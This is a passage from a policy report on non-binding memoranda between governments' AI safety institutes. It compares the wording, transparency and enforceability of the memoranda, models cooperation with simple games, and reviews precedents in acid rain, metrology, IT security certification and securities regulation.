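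The statement has no clauses on confidentiality, disputes or termination, and it hardly needs them. But if the two institutes later want to exchange a developer's confidential information, they will have to write confidentiality rules in another document. The drafting looks hurried, since the published version still has square brackets around the date of signature.

### The UK–US memorandum

The British government published a note that "summarises key elements" of the British–American memorandum of 1 April 2024 instead of the text itself. Yet this summary contains the most specific promise about testing in any of the three documents. The two institutes intended to "perform at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model".

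That promise has a number and an object. Choosing a publicly accessible model made it easier to keep, because the institutes did not need a developer to give them early access, and it gave outside researchers some chance of repeating the work. The summary does not set a deadline, so in its first years a critic could only have complained that the test had not happened yet. (Whether the institutes kept the promise belongs with the later history of the partnership.)

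The other promises are looser. The institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, explore staff exchanges and share information in accordance with national law "and contracts". The mention of contracts matters because an institute that tests a developer's unreleased model may have agreed not to pass on what it learns. The UK government's summary does not specify how often such agreements would prevent the two institutes from comparing results.

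British ministers told Parliament about the memorandum two weeks later. UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024) repeats the list of activities but does not include the memorandum's text. It is firmer than the summary on international testing standards, which the institutes "will work together to develop". In the summary, the partners only plan to cooperate with other governments on these standards. Without the memorandum, nobody outside the two governments can tell which version is closer to what they signed.

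The three documents compare as follows:

| | Australia–Canada, March 2026 | UK–Norway, November 2026 | UK–US, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available text | Full | Full | British summary |
| Main wording on testing | "may include" | "committed to explore" | "intend to" |
| Countable result | A workplan | None | At least one joint test |
| Deadline | 30 days for contacts, 180 for the workplan | None | None in the summary |
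| Legal disclaimer | Yes | Yes, for international and domestic law | None in the summary |
| Notice before ending | Six months | None | None in the summary |

### Secrecy and accountability

No court can enforce any of these documents, so pressure to keep the promises has to come from parliaments, journalists, researchers and the other participant. All but the other participant need to be told what was promised before they can apply that pressure. A government that publishes only a summary can choose which promises the public can hold it to. The British note, for instance, includes no terms for ending the partnership, though the memorandum itself may not have any either. How to end it became a practical question once American policy changed.

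British ministers have given two main reasons for keeping memoranda confidential, the sensitivity of what some contain and the wishes of the other signatories. The Foreign Office minister Baroness Chapman cited both in a written answer of April 2026, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Treaties* (2026), and gave defence as her example. She added that the government treats memoranda like other expressions of policy and may need to bring them to Parliament's attention where they raise questions of public importance, which ministers themselves judge.

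Parliament cannot easily check that judgement because it does not know which memoranda exist. Parallel Parliament's *China* (2026) records an answer from Seema Malhotra, another Foreign Office minister, confirming that the government has no consolidated list of its memoranda. DFAT does not keep a collection of Australia's memoranda either, and leaves the signed originals with the lead agency for each.

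Sensitivity is a strong reason to keep weapons-related test items and the weaknesses of unreleased models confidential. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the memorandum, which does not need to contain any of this. Australia and Canada were able to publish everything they signed because they left the details to a workplan and separate arrangements.

A partner's wishes are harder to assess from outside. In May 2026, less than three months after publishing its memorandum with Canada, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources released only an *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) for its agreement with Britain. The UK government's press release, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, describes the contents without giving the text. Australia evidently does not object to publication in principle,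 so Britain may have preferred a summary, but neither government explained the choice in its announcement. Britain does not always withhold the text either, since it published the Norway statement in full, as well as its memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Publication does not guarantee a clear answer, though. In March 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the government had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with those three companies. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, referred to the published texts and gave examples of current work. In one example, OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed dozens of vulnerabilities, which the AI Security Institute had helped to find, before releasing their models. This is a substantial result, but Parliament cannot learn from it what the companies had undertaken to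 do.

American law gives officials less discretion over publication. If a non-binding instrument is significant enough that the State Department must report it to Congress, the department must normally also publish the text within 120 days of the instrument taking effect. *International Commitments* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, estimated that the department had published all the non-binding instruments covered by the rule, and 78% of them on time, compared with 38% of binding agreements. The process is weaker at an earlier stage, when each agency decides whether its own document is significant. The State Department sends agencies a monthly request but does not ask them to confirm that they have nothing to report, so it cannot tell whether an agency that reports nothing has no memorandum or has left one out.

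The UK–US memorandum was signed after these rules took effect, so if the State Department counted it as significant, the United States should have published the text, even though Britain published only a summary. Finding it could still take some work. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains that the department posts such texts in monthly zip files, and GAO found no way to search them by country or subject.

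Even the American rules would probably not make a testing workplan public. The statute, reproduced in *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (Bradley, 2024), exempts documents that mainly set out technical details for a specific project under an instrument the government has already published. A plan for one joint AI test fits that description well. The chair or senior minority member of a foreign affairs committee can request such a document, and the State Department then has 30 days to provide it. A similar rule would be a sensible compromise in other countries, since legislators could check that a workplan exists without making the test questions public.

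Officials might object that publication makes governments more cautious, so they would write fewer promises that critics could count. The three documents do not settle this. The only one that specifies a joint test is the one Britain summarised rather than published, but Australia and Canada published their deadlines, and the vague statement with Norway might have been just as vague in private.

### A checklist for reading a memorandum

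These questions, drawn from the three texts, help to judge how much the participants have promised:

1. Which verb governs the clause on testing? "Will" is the strongest that a non-binding document normally contains, and "intend to" is a little weaker. "May include" and "explore" require almost nothing.
2. Could someone count the result? "At least one joint testing exercise" passes, whereas "closer cooperation" does not.
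3. Is there a deadline, and does the published text show when the time starts to run?
4. Who has to act? A named institute or official is easier to question than "the participants".
5. Where will the staff, computing power and money come from? If each side pays its own costs and expects no new spending, the poorer institute sets the limit.
6. What information is excluded? A bar on classified material, or a reference to contracts with developers, may remove the most important test results.
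7. Can a participant stop cooperating without giving notice? If every activity is optional, a six-month notice period changes little.
8. Will anyone outside see whether the work was done? Look for the full text first, and then for a duty to publish the workplan or the test results.

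## How can a promise that no court will enforce change what governments do?

A memorandum can make joint work easier for governments that already want it, which takes no enforcement. It can also discourage a government that is tempted to back out, but much less reliably, because this depends on whether the others notice a broken promise and respond to it.

### What changes when governments sign

Sometimes partners mainly need to know what the others will do. Two institutes may both accept several ways of scoring a hacking test, but they can compare results only if they choose the same one. A memorandum, or a workplan under it, can give them a shared reference point, which game theorists call a focal point. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, argue that parties will comply with a focal point, however it is named, if nobody later has a reason to deviate. They use "soft law"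 to mean legally nonbinding promises and rules that still shape what governments expect of each other.

Signing also gives particular officials tasks with deadlines. The Australian and Canadian departments, for example, set themselves deadlines for naming contacts and writing a workplan. No court would penalise a late workplan, but an official who would have to explain the delay to a named counterpart has a reason to finish on time, and can cite the deadline when asking a superior for staff.

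Technical staff may need permission to cooperate more than they need instructions. An evaluator who wants to send unpublished test code to a foreign colleague can justify it more easily if both employers have signed a document that covers such exchanges. Non-binding agreements seem to be commonly used this way. In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) collected more than 2,400 formal non-binding agreements between American agencies and foreign partners, many of them through freedom of information requests. They found that 53% provided for exchanging information and 20% for keeping it confidential.

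Officials told Bradley and colleagues that non-binding agreements are also quick to make. The Federal Trade Commission could get a text cleared by emailing the State Department's treaty office, which would reply with its approval or ask for "intend to" instead of "shall". An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that many foreign agencies, including those of Canada and Australia, can sign only non-binding documents on their own authority. Binding ones need approval from higher up, which can take years. In AI testing, a text that took years to approve might describe tests that every new model passes easily.

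Non-binding memoranda can also be revised quickly. The Federal Aviation Administration often signs a general non-binding memorandum, then adds an annex for a field of research and an appendix for each project. Officials can replace an appendix without changing the rest. AI institutes could replace a flawed scoring rule in the same way.

Guzman and Meyer doubt, however, that soft law is formally easier to amend than a treaty, since everyone may still have to agree. They think soft law makes it easier for one government to depart openly from the old rule and wait for the others to follow. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports through non-binding guidelines, used to rule out civilian nuclear trade with India. The United States negotiated its own deal with India in 2005–2006, and the group accepted it in September 2008 despite substantial criticism from members.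 This route works best when one government, or a small group, can lead. If three AI institutes each replaced a shared scoring rule with a different one, they would no longer have a common method.

The remaining mechanism is reputation. If a government breaks its word, others may want more in return for its next promise, or refuse to rely on it at all. Lipson (1991) argues in *Why are some international agreements informal?* that governments use treaties to make promises more credible by staking their national reputation on them. Governments stake less of their reputation on an informal agreement, so it restrains them less.

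### Choosing between two test protocols

Two small games show when an announcement is enough. Suppose governments X and Y must each adopt test protocol A or B. X has built its tools around A and Y around B, but both want comparable results. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to X and the second is its value to Y.

| | Y uses A | Y uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **X uses A** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
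| **X uses B** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

If each uses its own favourite, both get 1. Suppose they announce that they will both use A. Y would fall from 2 to 1 if it alone switched to B, and X would fall from 3 to 1 if it alone switched. Neither gains by switching, so no one needs to enforce the announcement. The same is true if they announce B.

Without an announcement, they would have to guess. The game has an equilibrium in which both choose at random, with X picking A two times in three and Y picking A one time in three. They then mismatch five times in nine and average about 1.67 each. Y prefers B, but it still does better with an announced A, which gives it 2, than by guessing.

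The main dispute comes before anyone signs, over whose protocol to adopt. Each government has reason to hold out for the one it prefers, because any government that gives way has to rebuild its tools. Guzman and Meyer think this kind of conflict makes an explicit agreement more useful, since an informal habit may never emerge when each side prefers a different one. They add that governments may still want a treaty if they suspect the payoffs will change later.

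### Choosing how strictly to test

In another game, each government decides whether to test its own companies' models strictly or loosely. Strict testing costs money and can delay a release. A government that tests loosely while its partner tests strictly gets its companies' products to market sooner and still learns from the partner's findings.

| | Y tests strictly | Y tests loosely |
|---|---|---|
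| **X tests strictly** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **X tests loosely** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

X does better by testing loosely whatever Y does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if Y is strict, and 2 instead of 1 if Y is loose. The same is true for Y, so both test loosely and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both tested strictly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an announcement does not solve it because it does not change any of the payoffs in the table.

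Governments will test again when the next model arrives, though, and that gives them a chance to retaliate. Suppose that each tests strictly until it catches the other testing loosely, and then tests loosely for ever. Game theorists call this a grim strategy. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value a government puts on a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. Staying strict is worth 3 in every round, or 3/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating is worth 4 now and 2 in every later round, or 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Staying strict is at least as good if

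δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 0.5.

A government that cheats gains 1 once and then loses 1 in every later round, so it stays strict if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. An election can lower that value below half. If X values next year at 90% of this year and sees only an even chance that Y will still be in the arrangement, its effective discount factor is 0.45, and X does better by cheating.

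The threshold of 0.5 also holds only if Y always notices when X tests loosely. If Y notices with probability q in each round, the threshold rises to 1/(1 + q), which is 0.67 when q is 0.5 and 0.8 when q is 0.25. If Y can never tell, no government that values the future less than the present will stay strict.

Poor visibility is a common problem. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, which draws on a dataset of nearly 200 treaties, calls missing information about performance "often a major barrier to cooperation". In AI testing it is especially awkward, because a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities may mean that the model is harmless or that the testers did not try very hard. A partner that takes part in the test can tell the difference much better than one that reads the report, at least between friendly governments. (Verification between rival states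 is much harder.)

Permanent retaliation is not very plausible either, since the retaliating government's own payoff also drops from 3 to 2 in every round. If it forgives after two rounds, the threshold rises to about 0.62. Retaliation is harder still in a group. In Guzman and Meyer's example, a small country violates a large environmental agreement, and the other members are unlikely to stop complying just to punish it. The same would probably be true if one of the Network's ten members tested loosely.

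A memorandum can still help in this game. If two governments both expect loose testing for ever, they will be proved right, so they need a way to come to expect strict testing instead. A text that defines strict testing helps each government recognise a lapse, and a schedule of joint tests gives each more future rounds of cooperation to lose if it cheats.

### Which parts of AI testing fit which game?

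*International “Standards” and International Governance* (Abbott, 2000) points out that international standards play very different roles in different circumstances. The table below sorts parts of AI testing by the game each resembles more. The sorting is this report's analysis, not a finding from the literature.

| Part of AI testing | Closer to | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Format of test reports | Choice of protocol | An institute gains little from a format that its partners cannot use |
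| Scoring rules | Choice of protocol | Results are worth more to everyone if they are comparable |
| Sharing access to unreleased models | Choice of strictness | The partner learns from the model, while the home country bears the risk of a leak |
| Publishing bad results | Choice of strictness | Every country can use the warning, but the home developer pays for it |
| Delaying a release | Choice of strictness | A competitor abroad may take the customers |

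By this classification, memoranda should work well for the technical parts of testing and badly for decisions that could leave a company or a country worse off. Those are also the decisions that matter most if a model turns out to be dangerous.

A scoring rule can begin as a matter of convenience and later become part of the choice between strict and loose testing. While a hacking score is used only for research, two institutes can agree on whatever number of attempts per task is convenient. If a government later blocks any model that scores above a fixed limit, a country whose company has built a model near that limit has a strong reason to insist on a single attempt, which gives a lower score.

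A developer may welcome foreign testers if they find flaws it wants to fix, as the British institute did for OpenAI and Anthropic. The home country then loses much less by sharing access than the table suggests. But officials cannot always tell what a partner stands to gain or lose, and a government that talks about comparability may really be worried about its national champion.

### Why governments may prefer the weaker promise

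Governments often negotiate a text in detail and then declare that it does not bind them, which is odd if a treaty would restrain them more. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) treats the strength of an agreement as a matter of degree. At the hard end, governments accept precise and legally binding obligations and let a third party, such as a court, interpret them. They can soften the wording, the obligation or the third party's role. A soft agreement is easier to reach and lets governments allow for uncertainty about the problem.

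This helps explain how the UK–US memorandum can be more specific about testing than the Council of Europe's binding convention. Guzman and Meyer attribute a related argument to the American law professor Kal Raustiala, who wrote in 2005 about the trade-off between form and substance. A government that gives up legal force can ask for more demanding content in return, so a non-binding agreement may change behaviour more than a treaty would.

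The trade-off does not guarantee demanding content, of course. The UK–Norway statement has neither legal force nor a promise that anyone could count.

Guzman and Meyer offer another reason, which they call loss avoidance. A company that breaks a contract usually pays damages to the other side, but a state that breaks a treaty mostly loses reputation, which its partner does not gain. Retaliation is worse because it hurts both sides. Stronger penalties therefore prevent some violations but destroy more value when a violation happens anyway.

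The strictness game can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose the governments play it once, and a government loses 0.5 in reputation if it breaks a memorandum and 1.5 if it breaks a treaty. It gains 1 by testing loosely while its partner tests strictly, so it would keep a treaty but break a memorandum. If commercial pressure doubles the gain to 2, the government breaks its promise in both cases, but under the treaty it loses an extra 1, which benefits nobody. Governments that expect such pressure have a reason to choose the memorandum, and they may well expect it in frontier AI, where a few months' delay can matter a great deal to a company.

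American officials gave more practical reasons in their interviews with Bradley and colleagues. The Environmental Protection Agency prefers non-binding documents because it often has no dedicated funding for the work and does not want a legal duty to continue if Congress cuts its budget. An antitrust official at the Justice Department said that "nonbindings can be thought of as trust-building exercises", which may lead to a binding agreement once the agencies know each other. The nuclear regulator's office, however, generally prefers binding agreements for sharing information because they emphasize the commitment more.

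Domestic politics matters too. Raustiala argued in a 2005 article that campaigners usually press for binding agreements, which they believe are more effective and which give them more chances to influence the process. Opinio Juris' *Raustiala on How International Law Works* (2008), a blog post, adds that soft law seems most common in technocratic areas where campaigners are weak. Guzman and Meyer are sceptical, because experienced campaigners should have learned that a treaty is not always the better tool. Test protocols are a technocratic matter, but whether to release a powerful model no longer is, so pressure for binding rules may grow first over release decisions.

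Governments use these documents more than they used to. In the database that Bradley and colleagues built, the number of new formal non-binding agreements rose gradually from 1989 and faster from the late 2000s. Agencies' older records are less complete, which would exaggerate the rise, but nearly all the officials the researchers interviewed also said that their agencies were relying on such agreements more. This shows that governments find the documents useful, but not that the documents change what governments do.

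### Would governments have done it anyway?

The most serious doubt about soft promises comes from a study of treaties, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996). By the mid-1990s, a group of scholars whom the study calls the managerial school had found that states generally comply with their international agreements, although hardly anyone enforces them. The group concluded that persuasion, technical help and openness work better than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted the finding but not the conclusion. States choose which treaties to make, and if they mostly promise what they would have done anyway, high compliance is weak evidence that the treaties changed their behavior.

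The three authors illustrate the point with a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost 75% of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district with no cuts. The orchestras make about the same small number of mistakes, so she concludes rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. To learn anything from the mistakes, she would have to account for the difficulty of the pieces.

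Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States can gain more by cheating on a deeper agreement, so a stronger threat of punishment is needed to deter it. In their model of two countries that cut tariffs, the threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a cut of 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

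They find the same pattern in real agreements. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 would have let the superpowers increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%. Most of the reduction in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. In trade, where governments did make deeper commitments, they also strengthened enforcement. The World Trade Organization ended the power of either side in a dispute to veto the ruling.

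The objection applies even more strongly to memoranda, because the participants choose the wording and can lawfully leave with few consequences. When two new AI institutes promise to run one joint test on a model that anyone can use, they may only be announcing what their staff already wanted to do. If they run the test, an outsider learns that they can carry out a plan, but gets no evidence that they would share a worrying result about an American or British company.

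Downs and colleagues see nothing wrong with shallow agreements as such, however, and they concede that some deep ones survive without enforcement. They also admit that nobody can measure depth well, because this requires guessing what would have happened without the agreement. They say their argument "fizzles" if prisoner's dilemmas are much less common in regulation than game theorists assume.

That last concession is important for test protocols because neither government in the protocol game has any reason to cheat, so compliance will be perfect without enforcement. Yet if both would otherwise have kept their own favourites, the announcement changes what Y does, raising X's payoff from 1 to 3 and Y's from 1 to 2. A promise can therefore affect what governments do even when neither is tempted to break it.

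The managerial school replies that states usually fall short of their commitments because the terms were vague, they lacked the capacity or circumstances changed. Young AI institutes do have such problems, and one that misses a joint test may need engineers more than a reprimand. But Downs and colleagues answer that many violations are deliberate, citing the subsidies and import quotas that governments used to protect farmers in breach of trade rules. A government that held back a bad test result to protect a company would also be acting deliberately, so more staff would not help.

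Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, accepts that compliance can overstate an agreement's effect but argues that it can also understate it. An agreement is effective if it changes how a state behaves, whether or not the state does everything it promised. Some governments join agreements they expect to fall short of because they want the commitment to put pressure on them or their successors. Suppose two institutes promise five joint tests and run three, when they would otherwise have run none. They have failed to comply, but their memorandum has achieved more than one whose participants promised a single test they had already planned.

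Meyer's reply is right about what to measure, but it does not show that good compliance means an agreement succeeded. Both sides of the debate still need to establish what the governments would have done without the agreement. For an AI memorandum, a researcher could check whether the institutes' budgets and test plans from before the signing already included the joint work.

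## What have non-binding memoranda achieved in other fields of testing and regulation?

Securities regulators began signing a non-binding memorandum in 2002, and researchers have since estimated its effects. Three other arrangements, on acid rain, national measurement laboratories and certificates for secure IT products, are also relevant to AI testing, but nobody seems to have measured their effects as carefully. Their history shows what the participants produced and where cooperation failed, although it is much weaker evidence of what would have happened without the arrangements.

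### Acid rain, 1980–1991

On 5 August 1980 the United States and Canada signed a document titled "Memorandum of Intent" on air pollution that crosses their border. It dealt mainly with acid rain, which forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from power stations, smelters and vehicles react in the air. The acid can fall hundreds of kilometres away and kill the fish in lakes whose surrounding rock cannot neutralise it.

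The memorandum's legal status is doubtful. In the text, reprinted in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Memorandum of Intent Between the Government of the United States of America* (1980), the two governments first "intend" to develop an agreement on air pollution and to use their existing powers in the meantime, but the section headed "Interim actions" uses "shall". The memorandum took effect on signature, its English and French versions were "equally authoritative", and the United States printed it in its treaty series. A court that applied the reasoning of the Somalia–Kenya case could well have found it binding, although the University of Oregon's treaty catalogue labels it non-binding. But neither government had to cut its emissions by any particular amount, so a court would have had little to enforce on the main question.

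The firm promises were about procedure. A coordinating committee under the two foreign ministries was to start formal negotiations by 1 June 1981, and technical groups were to prepare the ground. One group would estimate the amount of acid that sensitive lakes and forests could tolerate. Another would use atmospheric models to trace the pollution back to its sources and calculate how far each region had to reduce its emissions. A subgroup would estimate the cost of the equipment, a strategy group would assemble packages of measures, and lawyers would draft the agreement. Each group had one month to write a workplan and until January 1982 to report.

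The first of these steps failed. Canadian members of the impact group proposed limiting sulphate in rain and snow to 20 kilograms per hectare per year, which they expected to protect all but the most sensitive waters. The American members thought the science did not yet support a specific limit, so the modellers had no agreed target from which to calculate cuts. The groups' summaries appeared about a year after the deadline, according to the library record for *Executive summaries work group reports* (1983).

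Each side's view suited its government, although scientists can also honestly disagree about when the evidence justifies a limit. Canada received more of this pollution from the United States than it sent back. The Reagan administration, which took office less than six months after the signing, wanted more research and in 1982 rejected a Canadian proposal for both countries to halve their sulphur emissions.

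Canada and the United States made a binding agreement on air quality on 13 March 1991, more than ten years after their memorandum. It set objectives for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides and created a permanent Air Quality Committee, according to the International Nitrogen Management System's policy database. The preamble to the *Canada-United States Air Quality Agreement*, as published by the International Joint Commission, lists the 1980 memorandum and a 1986 report by two special envoys among the agreement's antecedents.

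The memorandum probably deserves only a small part of the credit. The American commitments on sulphur relied on amendments to the Clean Air Act from November 1990, four months earlier. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would call these commitments shallow, since domestic law already required the cuts. The working groups gave the two governments shared data, and the memorandum kept the subject on their agenda through a hostile period, but the outcome changed because of a shift in American politics.

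AI institutes could fail at the same point. They might agree on a test but not on which score counts as dangerous, especially if one country has the developers and the other has only users.

### How measurement laboratories check one another

Every industrial country has a national metrology institute, which keeps its standards for units such as the kilogram and the volt. The American institute, NIST, also houses the country's AI testers. If a manufacturer has a pressure gauge calibrated in Japan, a customer in Brazil needs some reason to trust the certificate. CGPM (1999), a resolution of the intergovernmental conference on weights and measures, records that by the late 1990s exporters and regulators increasingly wanted proof that measurements in different countries were equivalent.

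On 14 October 1999, institutes from 38 countries and two international organisations signed a mutual recognition arrangement drafted by the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999). In the text, CIPM calls it a technical arrangement among the institutes' directors and "not a diplomatic treaty". The signatories accept that it creates no binding rights, liabilities or obligations in national or international law.

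They undertook to recognise two things: each other's national standards, and the certificates that each institute issues to customers. The evidence for the first comes from key comparisons. A committee of specialists chooses a measurement that tests the main techniques in a field, and the participating laboratories all measure the same object or equivalent samples. The organisers derive a reference value, usually from the laboratories' own results. They then publish how far each laboratory was from it:

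d = x − x_ref

Here x is the laboratory's result, x_ref is the reference value and d is the deviation. The organisers publish d with its uncertainty, the range within which the true deviation probably lies. Together, these two numbers are called the laboratory's "degree of equivalence".

Suppose several laboratories weigh the same steel kilogram, and the reference value is 5 micrograms above one kilogram. Laboratory A reports 12 micrograms above, so its deviation is 7 micrograms, with an uncertainty of 20. Laboratory B reports 60 micrograms above, so its deviation is 55, with an uncertainty of 30. A's result agrees with the reference value because its deviation is smaller than the uncertainty. B has probably made an error it does not know about or understated its uncertainty. Subtracting A's deviation from B's compares the two laboratories directly and gives a difference of 48 micrograms.

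Not every institute can take part in every global comparison, so regional organisations run their own. A few laboratories take part in both the regional and the global comparison, and their results connect the two. This lets an institute that has only exchanged samples with its neighbours find out how far its results are from the global reference value.

Certificates need further checks because a laboratory that does well in one comparison may still do poor daily work. Each institute declares what it can measure and how accurately, and must show that it has a suitable quality system. Other institutes in its region review the declaration, sometimes with a visit, and a joint committee of the regional organisations then examines it. The declaration enters a public database only after these reviews. The database is run by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), a permanent organisation.

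The arrangement has grown steadily. CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016) reported almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 entries for measurement capabilities. By January 2021 the arrangement covered 258 institutes, according to BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021). These figures show that laboratories kept letting their peers see their errors for two decades without a legal duty to do so, but not how much more accurate the laboratories became or how much trade gained.

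This checking takes a lot of work, and the system eventually needed an overhaul. A working group reviewed it in 2015 and 2016. BIPM's *Review of the implementation and operation of the CIPM MRA* reports that the institutes had carried out most of the recommendations by the end of 2018, though the new database took until October 2019.

A more basic limit, present from the start, is that each signature covers the institute but not necessarily any other agency in its country, so a safety regulator may still refuse a foreign certificate. The committee expected governments to build wider trade and regulatory agreements on this technical foundation.

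The directors could rely on a non-binding arrangement partly because a binding one, the Metre Convention of 1875, already supplied the staff, the premises and a committee with the authority to settle disagreements. That treaty created the BIPM, which member states pay for. The arrangement therefore does not prove that laboratories can manage without treaties.

### Security certificates for IT products

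The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. A vendor sets out what its product should protect against, a licensed laboratory tests it, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Vendors used to need a separate evaluation in each large market, so certification bodies from a few countries agreed in 1998 to recognise one another's certificates. A wider group replaced their arrangement in May 2000.

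The participants in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement state that it has no binding effect in national or international law and agree not to take one another to court over it. The arrangement has two levels of membership. Some countries issue certificates, and before a new one may do so, experts from existing members watch its certification body handle a real evaluation. Existing members also reassess the issuers from time to time. Other countries only accept certificates, so they need much less expertise. Cyprus joined this second group in August 2025 (Common Criteria, *News and Events*, 2025).

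In 2014 the participants narrowed the range of certificates they recognise. The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL 1 to EAL 7, which describe how deeply the laboratory examines a product. The participants had previously recognised certificates up to EAL 4. Under the new arrangement, general recognition stops at EAL 2, with an optional check on how the vendor fixes flaws, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's federal office for information security. Certificates also qualify if the laboratory worked strictly from a "collaborative protection profile", a shared set of requirements and tests for one type of product.

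The reason was that the participants wanted results that another laboratory could reproduce at reasonable cost. At the middle levels, much depends on how an evaluator reads the design documents and looks for weaknesses, so two competent laboratories might do quite different work and issue the same certificate. Evaluations were also slow and expensive, and a product could be out of date before its certificate arrived. A collaborative profile makes results easier to reproduce because it tells every laboratory what to test on a type of product, such as an encrypted drive. Vendors, laboratories, governments and academics write the profiles together, according to Common Criteria's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)*. They also keep revising them, and in late 2025 one group was taking public comments on changes to its tests for encrypted drives.

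This meant that governments stopped accepting some certificates they had once accepted, but it probably kept the arrangement useful. Under a separate agreement, a smaller group of European certifiers continued to recognise one another's work up to EAL 4, and higher for products such as smart cards. Countries that know each other's laboratories well can trust more of each other's judgements than a larger and more varied group can.

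The arrangement has no permanently staffed body to monitor compliance. Critics cited in the encyclopedia article *IEC 15408* object to this, and add that nobody controls how vendors make a product after it is certified. Updates cause a similar problem because a certificate applies only to the version the laboratory tested. AI developers change their models and safeguards far more often than most firewall makers release a new product.

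### Securities regulators and the memorandum of 2002

A securities regulator that suspects insider trading may need bank records from another country, where it has no power to demand them. Regulators used to rely on court requests, which could take years, or on memoranda between two countries. The signatories of these memoranda sometimes admitted that they had no legal authority to share what they promised. When governments wanted to trace terrorist money after the 11 September 2001 attacks, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) wrote one memorandum for all its members.

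IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002) states in paragraph 6 that its provisions "are not intended to create legally binding obligations", but its practical terms are demanding. Under these terms, a regulator that receives a request will hand over the information it holds, obtain bank and brokerage records, identify the real owners of an account and seek statements from witnesses. It cannot refuse on the grounds that the suspected conduct is legal in its own country. It can refuse for reasons of public or essential national interest, which is a wide exception, but it has to explain why.

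IOSCO lets a regulator sign only after it has shown that it can lawfully do all this. An applicant answers nine questions about its powers and attaches the laws that support each answer. According to IOSCO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, one of seven verification teams checks the answers, a screening group makes a recommendation, and three committee chairs decide. An applicant that falls short learns which powers it lacks. It can then join a public list of members that have committed to seeking the powers they lack from their legislatures.

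Because of this screening, a non-binding memorandum led countries to pass binding laws. They created exceptions to bank secrecy and to statutes that made it a crime to give information to foreign officials. IOSCO increased the pressure in 2005, when it gave members five years to sign or risk losing their voting rights. It later published the names of those that had not signed, as Finextra's *Iosco names and shames non-signatories to MMoU on the exchange of information* reports. Market access was another incentive to sign. According to Markets Media, India required foreign investors in its shares and mutual funds to live in a country that had signed the memorandum or had a similar arrangement with the Indian regulator.

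The memorandum had eight signatories in its first year and 129 by its twentieth anniversary, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU 20 years of facilitating cross border enforcement cooperation*. In 2017 regulators used it to make 4,803 requests, fewer than 600 of which came from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

### Did the securities memorandum change anything?

Silvers enclosed two of his own studies of the memorandum with *Outsourcing and third-party relationships* (2021), a letter to an international body of financial authorities. In the first, published in 2020, he asked whether the SEC took more action against foreign companies listed in the United States once it could expect help from their home regulators. The data cover 1,652 companies from 59 countries between 1995 and 2010. Countries applied at different times, so he could compare companies whose home regulator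 had applied with companies whose regulator had not applied by the same year.

The SEC acted in 0.63% of company-years without the memorandum and in 1.92% with it. This threefold difference overstates the memorandum's effect, because the SEC was becoming more active against foreign companies in general: it acted against 0.3% of them in 1995 and about 2.5% in 2005. After Silvers controlled for year and country, the odds of enforcement were still a little more than twice as high with the memorandum.

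Silvers also studied the spread, the gap between the price at which a dealer buys a share and the slightly higher price at which it sells. Dealers widen the spread if they fear that the other side knows something they do not. If cooperation deters insider trading and fraud, spreads should narrow, especially for shares listed outside the company's home country. He compared cross-border shares with purely domestic ones in the same market and quarter, using more than 1.1 million quarterly observations from 2000 to 2014. Spreads on foreign-listed shares narrowed by 25–35% once both countries' regulators had signed. Spreads on the same companies' shares at home narrowed by 6–9%, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

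Investors also shifted money toward companies that the SEC could now supervise better. *Regulatory cooperation and foreign portfolio investment* (Lang, Maffett and colleagues, 2020) used the holdings of mutual funds around the world to compare foreign companies that were also listed in the United States with companies from the same countries that were not. Foreign investment in the US-listed companies rose by $110 billion relative to the others.

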